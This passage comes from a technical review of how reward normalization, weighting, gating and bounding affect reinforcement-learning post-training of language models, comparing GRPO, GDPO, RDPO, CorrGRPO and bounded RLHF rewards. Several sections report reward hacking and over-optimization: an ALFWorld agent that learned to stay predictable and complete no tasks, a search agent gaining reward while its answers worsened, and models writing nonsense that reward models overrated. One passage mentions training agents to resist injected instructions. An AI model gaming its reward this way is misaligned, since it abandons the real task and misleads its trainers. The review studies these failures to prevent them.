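The balance between the two rewards stays the same, and only the size of their sum changes. Bai and colleagues trained their models on four tasks, three of which had two rewards each. For those three, whitening mainly stopped correlated rewards from giving one task more influence than another. The fourth task, general writing, had three rewards, so whitening could also change the balance among them.

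Whitening is riskier when the rewards have unequal weights. Olaleye and colleagues whitened two rewards with weights of 1 and 0.3, and showed that the second reward's effective weight becomes negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so the model gets more total reward by failing on the second reward. This happened in a run on school mathematics problems, where the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. RDPO adds the whitened rewards with equal weights, which prevents this reversal when there are two rewards with equal spreads.

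Bai and colleagues first tested RDPO on a small model. It scored higher than GDPO on six of seven tests, including instruction following (83.6% against 78.6%) and AIME (60.4% against 58.5%). On creative writing it scored 21.5%, below GDPO's 24.0% and the 30.1% the model scored before training. Using either of RDPO's two stages alone gave a higher creative writing score than using both.

They then trained Meituan's larger LongCat-Flash model with RDPO and with GRPO. RDPO did better on 12 of 14 tests. The largest gains were in open-ended writing and difficult prompts, where it scored 89.0% and 76.1%, compared with 82.5% and 65.8% for GRPO. Creative writing improved this time, so the loss in the small model may have been specific to that model or due to chance. Differences on mathematics and code were mostly below two percentage points. They did not test GDPO on this model, so we can't tell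 how much of the gain came from RDPO's additions and how much would have come from normalizing each reward first.

### CorrGRPO: changing only the divisor

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, went back to adding first. Their method, published in September 2026, leaves the summed reward alone and changes the number that divides it. GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the totals, equals the square root of the sum of all the covariances between rewards, including each reward's variance. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

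advantage = (total − mean total) ÷ √(sum of all correlations between rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1 as long as the reward varies within the group. The divisor is √2 for two uncorrelated rewards and 2 for two identical ones.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three rewards. The first two have a correlation of 0.98, while the third varies much more and is almost unrelated to them. The third reward's variance makes up 91% of the sum inside GRPO's square root, so the correlation between the first two hardly affects the divisor. That correlation has a large effect in CorrGRPO, where the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32 and every advantage in the group becomes 1.7 times as large.

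But the third reward still dominates the numerator. Its standard deviation is about nine times that of either of the others, so it has about nine times their hidden weight in deciding which rollouts to reinforce. For any given prompt, CorrGRPO pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO and changes only how much that prompt counts relative to others. This preserves the designer's weights on raw points, but it does not help when the rewards have arbitrary units.

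CorrGRPO also differs from GDPO in the two-rollout example. It gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, because in the second case the two rewards are perfectly correlated within the group and the divisor doubles. Liu and colleagues regard success on both rewards as stronger evidence that a rollout is better. Hu and colleagues regard a correlated reward as partly redundant, and note that duplicating a reward should not double the advantage. Both views can be reasonable. Correctness and safety might coincide by chance in a small group and still deserve separate credit, but two tests for the same formatting error do not.

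Hu and colleagues trained coding models on seven rewards, including ones for code running without errors, passing every test and running quickly. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
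| 3 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO scored highest at every model size, while GDPO and GRPO scored almost the same at the three smaller sizes. Hu and colleagues also combined CorrGRPO with GDPO by changing the divisor in GDPO's batch step. This should make little difference, because GDPO has already brought the spreads closer together. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%, so differences of that size may be noise. CorrGRPO's lead of 0.8 percentage points over GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore uncertain, but its lead of 4.2 points at 7 billion is more convincing.

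On an external tool-calling test, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points for three models. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On a benchmark that the agents had not trained on, a 7-billion-parameter model's combined score for usefulness and security fell from 42.0% to 31.4% with GRPO but rose to 47.9% with CorrGRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% with GRPO and 58.6% with CorrGRPO.

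When only one reward varies within a group, CorrGRPO divides by 1, which makes it the same as GRPO without division by the spread. Liu and colleagues' model never learned the correct format when trained with that variant of GRPO. Comparing CorrGRPO with that variant on the same rewards would show how much the correlations contribute to CorrGRPO's gains.

### Range adaptation without a stable exchange rate

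GDPO most closely resembles range adaptation in the orbitofrontal cortex, because it rescales each reward by its own spread before adding the rewards together. In the monkeys, however, a later stage of the decision circuit kept the exchange rate between juices stable. GDPO has no such stage, so when the spread of one reward doubles, each point of that reward gets half as much weight, and the batch step does not restore the previous exchange rate.

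The comparison set also comes from a different source, because an experimenter decides which amounts of juice to offer a monkey, while a language model produces its own comparison set by writing the rollouts. As the model improves, the average reward of its rollouts rises, so a response that would have earned a positive advantage early in training may earn a negative one later. If all the rollouts for a prompt earn identical rewards, GRPO's advantages are zero whether the responses are excellent or useless.

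RDPO's first stage resembles coding in the fly's eye, where neurons use each level of activity about equally often. RDPO also maps scores onto a fixed distribution, but it uses a bell curve and keeps some information about the size of the gaps between scores. Whitening resembles divisive normalization in vision, which reduces the statistical dependencies between parts of an image. Neurons have to fit their signals into a limited range of firing rates, whereas a training program can store very large numbers, and RDPO compresses scores to keep one rollout from dominating an update.

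Like divisive normalization, GRPO and CorrGRPO use the same divisor for every option in the set. This leaves the order of the totals unchanged, whereas normalizing each reward before adding can change it. Divisive normalization divides by the sum of the options' values, but GRPO's divisor depends on how far the totals differ, and CorrGRPO's depends on whether the rewards rise and fall together. Adding the same amount to every rollout's reward changes neither GRPO's divisor nor CorrGRPO's.

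The parietal neurons also rescale value while the monkey is choosing, whereas the language-model methods rescale rewards only during training. A trained model doesn't compute an advantage when it generates a response, so normalization can affect the response only through what the model learned.

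## Training runs that normalization harmed, and making one reward conditional on another

GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, so when the rollouts score nearly alike, trivial differences can produce full-strength updates, as with the wrong answers that differed only in length.

### How the division cancels a small weight

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and a bonus of up to 0.1 for a minor skill. It attempts each task four times. The table leaves out the bonus in the group with two successes.

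| Group | Totals | Advantages with division by the spread | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87 | 5, 5, −5, −5 |
| No successes | 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 | 1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 | 0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 |
| No successes, bonus cut to a tenth | 0.006, 0.005, 0.005, 0.004 | 1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 | 0.001, 0, 0, −0.001 |

With the division, cutting the bonus to a tenth makes no difference to the advantages. If every attempt fails, and the bonus is a weight λ times a skill score s, the weight cancels:

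advantage = λ × (s − mean of s) ÷ (λ × spread of s) = (s − mean of s) ÷ spread of s

Training code usually adds a constant such as 0.000001 to the divisor, but this matters only when the spread is about that small. A floor of 1 on the divisor, like the one in DreamerV3, would leave a difference of 0.01 unchanged.

Groups without a success are common when tasks are hard. An agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will fail all four attempts at a task 66% of the time.

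### An agent that learned to be predictable

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this problem in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A language model with 4 billion parameters had up to 50 steps to complete each task, and earned 10 points for success and nothing for failure. To give it more frequent feedback, Wang also rewarded it for predicting what it would observe next, such as its location and the state of containers. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the model earned a reward for improving on its previous score:

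prediction reward = 0.1 × (current score − previous score)

This looks safe because the intermediate scores cancel over an episode. If the scores are 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the rewards are 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03. They sum to 0.05, which is 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first. The total cannot exceed 0.1, which is one-hundredth of the reward for success.

But Wang's training program normalized using the mean and spread of the individual step rewards, not these totals. Each group of four episodes had up to 200 step rewards, which kept varying even when their totals were tiny. In groups where every episode failed, the advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without division by the spread.

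The model's success rate peaked at 34% after 25 training steps and had fallen to zero by step 85. At the end, the model predicted its observations perfectly and used all 50 steps of every episode, but completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which the brain minimizes surprise, namely why animals don't stay in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

The decline reinforced itself because, as the model succeeded less often, more groups contained only failures, and the prediction reward had more influence in those groups. Training also collapsed with models of 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, with 8 or 16 episodes per group, and with the weight on prediction cut from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 at all three weights, as expected from the cancellation.

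Wang then changed one part of the training at a time. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate, averaged over the last six checks during training.

| Added reward | Normalization | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Subtract mean, divide by spread | 49.5% |
| Prediction | Subtract mean, divide by spread | 1.0% |
| Prediction | Subtract mean only | 51.6% |
| None | Subtract mean only | 52.6% |
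| Prediction | Subtract mean, divide by spread, skip groups with no success | 39.6% |
| Prediction | Normalize separately, as in GDPO, with a cap | 31.2% |
| Random noise | Subtract mean, divide by spread | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the model did just as well without the prediction reward. Skipping the groups with no success also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the training samples at each step. Normalizing the prediction reward separately did not solve the problem, because a separate z-score also enlarges small differences. The cap kept the result small, but the model still performed worse than with no prediction reward.

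The noise had the same variance as the prediction reward at each step, but the model could not influence it. Success fell by 26 percentage points without collapsing to zero. Magnified noise is therefore harmful in itself, but complete collapse seems to require a reward that the model can learn to control. Such a reward is not always enough, since two other controllable rewards, one for progress in prediction and one for recalling facts, lowered the success rate to 28.1% and 44.3% without a complete collapse. Every run also had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which the division magnified too, yet the runs with no added reward trained normally. Avoiding invalid actions probably helps with the task, unlike staying somewhere predictable.

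The remedy has to come early. When Wang switched off the division 70 steps after a model had collapsed, the advantages shrank as expected, but the model still failed every task at the next 11 checks. A model that always fails has no successful episodes to learn from. Reducing the prediction weight to zero saved a run only if the weight reached zero during the early period of improvement.

Results from a second environment suggest that the harm can occur even when task rewards don't tie exactly. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the task score is continuous, so episodes in a group rarely all earn the same score. In an easier version, the model trained with the prediction reward still did worse than with ordinary training from the start. In a harder version, it kept up with ordinary training for about 60 steps and then collapsed.

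This is the strongest of the three reports of failed runs. Wang trained 74 models, recorded predictions before the relevant runs finished, and isolated the effect of the division by changing only one setting. The difference between 1.0% and 51.6% is far too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences could be. Wang worked alone, ran many variants only once, and used a quarter of the usual amount of training. Some models also collapsed for a different reason. When Wang trained the 8-billion-parameter model directly on correct predictions, without a prediction reward, two of three runs ended with no successes.

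### GPU kernels and a search agent

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. These researchers at AMD gave a kernel 0.4 points for compiling, another point for correct results, and a bounded reward for speed:

speed reward = 0.375 × (log₂ of the speedup)², up to a maximum of 1.5

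Doubling the speed earns 0.375 points, and the reward stops growing at four times the original speed. This cap limits the effect of large timing errors, but the division can still magnify small ones. If all eight kernels in a group are correct and seven run at the original speed, but a timing error makes the eighth appear 5% faster, the eighth earns only 0.002 extra points but gets an advantage of 2.47. If all eight compile but only one is correct, that kernel also gets an advantage of 2.47, although it earned a whole point more than the others.

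Liu, Huang and colleagues report that unstable gradients caused training to collapse under standard normalization, and that removing the division solved the problem. On a benchmark of 184 kernels, the share that the model got right within three attempts rose from 10.3% before reinforcement learning without the division to 33.2% afterwards.

The paper describes the collapse in only two sentences and gives no training curves, number of runs, or final score for a model trained with the division. A separate summary of the reward design lists advantages of about 0.5 without the division and about 0.00000001 with it, which is puzzling because dividing by a small spread should make advantages larger. Values that close to zero suggest groups with identical rewards, and removing the division would not help those groups. The paper is therefore better evidence that removing the division worked for this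 team than that magnification caused the collapse.

In the third report, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward measured how closely its answer matched the correct one, and another measured how well the retrieved text supported the answer. Three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed commands. Verma tried four versions of a method called Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO). This method is separate from NVIDIA's GDPO, but both normalize each reward within the group before combining them.

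None of the four versions matched Verma's earlier agent, which used a single combined reward. Verma logged the first as failed and the second as unstable, without noting when either stopped. The third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma argues that the rewards were too closely related to normalize separately, and that doing so weakened the signal for correct answers. The second point is plausible, because if five rewards have equal weights and all vary within a group, separate normalization gives correctness only a fifth of the total weight. But running out of memory isn't evidence about normalization, and the later versions changed the rewards as well as the method. Without accuracy figures for the four runs, the log is a reason to be careful with NVIDIA's method but not much evidence against it.

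Removing the division can also do harm. Without it, Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model never learned the correct format. The division magnifies small differences, which helps when they reflect something the designers want, such as the correct format, but does harm when they reflect timing errors or a preference for predictable rooms.

### Lowering the weight on length

A designer who finds that a secondary reward has too much influence will probably try lowering its weight first. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with DeepSeek-R1-7B, using the same 4,000-token limit as before. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. They also tried a gate, which gave the length reward only if the answer was correct. The table shows GDPO's results on AIME.

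| Weight on length | Accuracy, no gate | Over-long, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Over-long, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight barely changed the model's behaviour. Even at a quarter of the original weight, only 3.9% of responses were too long, compared with 85.6% before this training. The result was similar with GRPO, where over-long responses rose from 2.1% at full weight to 2.3% at half and 4.9% at a quarter.

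Liu and colleagues say this happens because a model can shorten its responses much more easily than it can solve harder problems. How the methods handle groups of wrong answers probably contributes too. Under GRPO, if every answer to a problem is wrong, the weight on length cancels, as Wang's weight on prediction does. GDPO applies its weights after normalizing each reward, so halving the weight on length halves the advantages in such a group. But the shorter wrong answers still get higher advantages, and over hundreds of training steps the model can learn to be brief even from this weaker signal.

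### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers. In general form, with t as the threshold:

secondary reward = its usual amount if the primary reward is at least t, otherwise 0

When the rewards have equal weights and there is no gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each earn 1 point. With the gate, the short wrong answer earns nothing. The table shows how the gate changes GDPO's advantages before the batch step in a group with one response of each kind.

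| Response | Advantage, no gate | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.73 | 2.37 |
| Correct and long | 0 | 0.37 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | −1.37 |
| Wrong and long | −1.73 | −1.37 |

Without the gate, training treats the two middle responses as equally good. The gate ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones and still favours the shorter correct answer. If all the answers are wrong, every reward is zero, so the division has no differences to magnify and the group produces no update. Giving Wang's prediction reward only in successful episodes would have had the same effect in groups where every episode failed.

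At full weight, the gate raised the model's AIME accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiment from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before this training. But the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. That tradeoff is good if the length limit exists to save computation, but poor if a response over 4,000 tokens is useless.

Across all five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 4.9%. The AIME gain is between one and two problems, and these comparisons involve only one model, so the five-test average is the better guide to how much the gate helps. With GRPO, at full weight, the gate left average accuracy unchanged at 68.3% and raised the share of over-long responses from 0.9% to 10.7%.

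Liu and colleagues also report that changing the weights had more predictable effects once the gate was in place. This is clearest for GRPO, whose share of over-long AIME responses rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% as the weight on length fell. With GDPO, almost all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

### Smooth gates, vetoes and essential criteria

Verma used a gate in the search agent for a different reason. With a plain sum of the five rewards and penalties, the agent learned to collect points for good search behaviour while its answers got worse. Between about steps 500 and 1,000, its training score rose to about 0.50, while its accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at about step 1,300. Verma suspected that the limit on response length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

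The revised reward multiplies the secondary terms by a gate that opens gradually:

reward = F + F × sigmoid(F) × (secondary rewards − penalties)

F measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.73 over that range. The gate is therefore 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A partly right answer can still receive some reward for good search behaviour, which a strict threshold might not allow.

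The formula also gates the penalties, so a completely wrong answer earns zero whether the agent searched once or twenty times. The agent therefore has no reason to search less on questions it can't answer. A designer could avoid this by gating the secondary rewards but not the penalties.

Verma reports that the agent no longer gained reward by getting worse, and that a version without the gate performed worse and its performance declined. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The book gives two different averages for the same final agent, 30.8% and 23.1%, each from tests with 500 questions per dataset, and says the conflict is unresolved.

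A veto cancels the whole score, whereas the gates described so far withhold only the secondary rewards. In text-to-image training, for example, a veto could give zero to an attractive picture that leaves out the object the user asked for. Meituan's LongCat-Flash, the larger model that Bai and colleagues trained with RDPO, has such a rule for responses graded against a rubric (a list of criteria). A response that fails an essential criterion gets a rubric score of zero.

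Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion and four minor ones. If each is worth 1 point and the points are summed, a response that meets only the minor criteria scores 4 out of 5. Raising the weight on the essential criterion to 5 would prevent the minor points from making up for failing it. But in a group where every response fails the essential criterion, differences in minor points would still determine which responses are reinforced, and GRPO's division would magnify those differences. With the veto, all those responses score zero.

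A veto therefore makes sense for requirements that a response either meets or doesn't, such as including the requested object. It is riskier for a quality that a program or model scores unreliably, because one wrong score cancels all the other reward for that response.

### When the model rarely meets the first condition

Gates and vetoes reduce feedback, most of all on hard tasks. Liu, Huang and colleagues consider a model that writes a correct kernel 6% of the time and makes eight attempts at each task. If only correct kernels receive a reward, about 61% of these groups of eight contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them.

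A gated secondary reward needs even more successes, because the model can learn which correct kernels are faster only when a group contains at least two correct ones. The table assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no success | Groups with at least two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 61% | 8% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 96% |

At a success rate of 6%, only one group in twelve would have two or more correct kernels to compare for speed. The speed reward then mostly adds to the credit for being correct. This may be what the designer wants early in training, but the model will learn little about speed until it succeeds more often.

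Verma warns against relying on a gate when the model almost never succeeds, and recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. The AMD team did all three. Without the initial training, their model got 8.5% of the benchmark kernels right instead of 33.2%. They estimate that giving 0.4 points for compiling raised the share of useful feedback from almost nothing to about 44%.

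Partial credit brings back some of the risk that a gate removes, since a kernel that compiles but computes the wrong result still earns 0.4 points. If it is the only one of eight to compile, dividing by the spread gives it an advantage of 2.47, the same as a correct kernel would get in its place. Without the division, its advantage is 0.35, compared with 1.23 for a correct kernel, which earns 1.4 points before any reward for speed.

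## Bounded rewards in training on human preferences

A program can check whether code compiles, but not whether advice is helpful. To train a language model for qualities like helpfulness, designers collect human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These scores have no upper limit, and several researchers have tried to make training more reliable by imposing one.

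### Scores with no zero and no ceiling

To collect the judgements, designers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

chance that people prefer A to B = σ(r of A − r of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 4 predicts 98%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

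Only the difference between two responses' scores affects the predicted preference, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out. A 3 could mean a poor response to one prompt and an excellent response to another. The scores also have no ceiling. Predicting a 99% preference takes a difference of 4.6, predicting 99.9% takes 6.9, and no finite difference reaches 100%.

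A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training can push a model towards responses that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a small Gemma model. When a user wanted slides on chip design in aerospace, the model strung technical words together into nonsense about "celestial gardens". When another wanted to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches at length without comparing the prices.

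Designers usually try to limit the damage by penalizing the model for straying from its original behaviour. Training then maximizes:

average reward − γ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and γ sets the weight of the penalty.

### A logarithm that turns addition into "and"

In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward ÷ γ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose people would prefer one response to a reference response 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time, so that their scores differ by 2.3. With γ at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. Wang and colleagues argue that a person would see little difference between the two responses if the reference is already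 good, and they doubt that a reward model can distinguish them reliably.

They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference, and aim to multiply each response's original probability by its chance of being good. The reward that does this is the logarithm of that chance:

transformed reward = ln σ(r − r of the reference)

In the example, training now makes the second response less than 1% more likely relative to the first. Subtracting the reference's score also makes zero mean the same thing for every prompt, namely that the response scored the same as the reference.

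If a response has to be both helpful and harmless, Wang and colleagues transform each score into the logarithm of a probability and add the results. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless, provided the two judgements of that response are independent. The table compares two responses, with scores measured relative to the reference.

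| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Raw sum | Transformed sum | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −2 | 2 | −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15 | 12% |
| 1, 1 | 2 | −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 | 53% |

The raw sums tie because the first response's helpfulness makes up for its harmfulness. The transformed sums favour the balanced response. The judgements may not be independent, for example if some judges are lenient about everything, but the balanced response is ahead either way. Whatever the relationship between the judgements, the chance that both are favourable is between 10% and 12% for the first response and between 46% and 73% for the balanced one.

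The transform has an upper bound of 0 but no lower bound. A score 10 points below the reference becomes −10, so one very low score can outweigh any number of excellent ones. This helps if the response really is dangerous, but does harm if the reward model has made a mistake.

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on a small PaLM 2 model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores on the prompt. When they trained on one quality at a time, models trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every distance from the original model, as judged by both a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model. The transform also reduced two habits that the raw scores had encouraged,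 formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor or lawyer.

For the combined goal, a response counted as a success only if it beat the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both with training and when the researchers left the model untrained and picked the best of up to 191 responses. The gain appeared even when the model stayed close to the original, where there is little over-optimization, so at least part of it seems to come from requiring both qualities. However, the larger reward model had learned from the same human judgements as the small ones and may share some of their errors.

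The formula needed both the reference and the log-sigmoid. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, since shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves the best trade-off unchanged. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than raw scores. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens before the model has learned much. If it is too high, the curve is almost straight and the transform has little effect. With two qualities, the references also serve as weights, because a lower reference for one quality flattens its reward sooner and shifts training towards the other.

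### A sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling

Fu and colleagues leave out the logarithm. Their reward, called Preference as Reward, is the reward model's own estimate of the chance that people would prefer the response to one from the original model:

reward = σ(r − r of the reference)

By default they average this over ten reference responses, although one worked about as well. The table compares the two transforms.

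| Score relative to reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.00 | 0.00005 |
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training starts, and flattens as the model improves. Fu and colleagues chose this shape because it kept training stable.

They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts and compared the sigmoid with seven other methods. The table shows the five methods that transform the reward. The win rate is against the original model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and is adjusted for response length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10. A language model judged both benchmarks.

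| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Z-score | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Range normalization | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clipped reward failed completely even though it was bounded at every moment, possibly because its limits followed the running mean and so rose with the scores. The sigmoid's reference comes from the original model, which never changes. Range normalization also had moving limits and did well at first, but its win rate declined during a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid's held steady.

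The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The two teams used different models, data and penalties, so the cause is unclear. Fu and colleagues used a weak KL penalty, with a weight γ of 0.005. At that weight, even small differences in reward on the flat part of either curve matter. In theory, raising a response's preference from 99% to 99.9% would still make it about six times as likely, whereas with a γ of 1 it would become less than 1% more likely. The effect of a ceiling on the reward therefore depends on the weight of the penalty.

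Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to the critic, which estimates future reward poorly when rewards are very large. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance the critic has to learn, but at the settings they used, that limit is a million. A simpler argument is more convincing. The reward model gives one score, at the end of the response, and a score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

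In tests on another dataset, the raw score caused training to collapse in two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while the sigmoid kept it stable. Qwen3-4B-Base trained normally with either reward. The sigmoid did little to raise the best quality reached during training. Its main benefit was to keep quality high for longer, which makes it easier to choose when to stop training. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons and agreed with the automated judge about 75% of the time.

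The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Another reason may be that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of responses. Four responses that score 6, 7, 8 and 9 points above the reference get almost equal sigmoid rewards, between 0.998 and 1.000, but GRPO then gives them advantages of −1.42, 0.05, 0.59 and 0.79. Training therefore still favors the higher scores, despite the sigmoid's ceiling. With Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% against 81%.

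### When the penalty fails to hold the model back

A KL penalty is meant to keep the model's outputs in the range where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The model can then raise its average score without limit, incurring almost no penalty, while its outputs get no better.

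Suppose the original model writes a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or e^(−t), which is not. Training raises that probability to 10/t but otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of responses unchanged. The average score rises by about 10 or more in both cases, but the trained model's divergence from the original differs greatly between them.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
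|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model behaves differently in only one response out of a million. If that response earns its enormous score through an error, average quality has not improved.

Limiting the reward for each response prevents this. If no response can earn more than 1, changing one response in a million can raise the average by at most a millionth. The limit has to apply before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that putting the average score through a sigmoid makes the problem worse. Once the average is near the ceiling, raising it further adds almost nothing to the reward, so the model gains most by reducing the penalty. Rare enormous errors let it do so while keeping its average high.

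The result describes a risk more than it explains existing failures. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would score unusually well, but the best one they found would have required a large divergence for a tiny gain. Yet over-optimization is common in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because errors and quality are not independent, so the features that inflate a score also make the response worse. Bounding the reward does less to fix errors of that kind, because a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first still ranks first after any order-preserving transform.

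The spacing between scores still matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, stretched a reward model's scores by raising their magnitudes to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the scores in the same order. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the stretched scores with a KL penalty, the model's quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed.

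Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse without limiting the reward. The Rényi divergence more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of any response. In the heavy-tailed example above, one version of this penalty rises from 11.5 to 20.7 down the table, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The experiment used artificial heavy tails, so it shows that the penalty can work but not how often designers need it.

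### Bounded rewards in newer experiments

Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, tested bounded scores in a composite reward for designing drug-like molecules. A language model had to improve some properties of a molecule and leave others unchanged. The researchers scored each property with a sigmoid centred on its target, and set the steepness according to how large an improvement had to be to matter for that property. They combined the scores by taking their geometric mean. This ranks molecules in the same order as the sum of logarithms that Wang and colleagues use, but stays between 0 and 1. For GDPO, they used a formula that emphasizes the weakest property. The table shows the share of molecules that met the goals.

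| Reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Nonlinear combination | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| Nonlinear combination with sigmoids | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the plain average made the model worse. The sigmoids added about 10 percentage points for both methods, but they both limit the scores and put them on a common scale, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. How the scores are combined matters as much as their limits. If a designer adds two sigmoid rewards, a response scoring 10 on one quality and −10 on the other earns 1.00, the same as a response that matches the reference on both.

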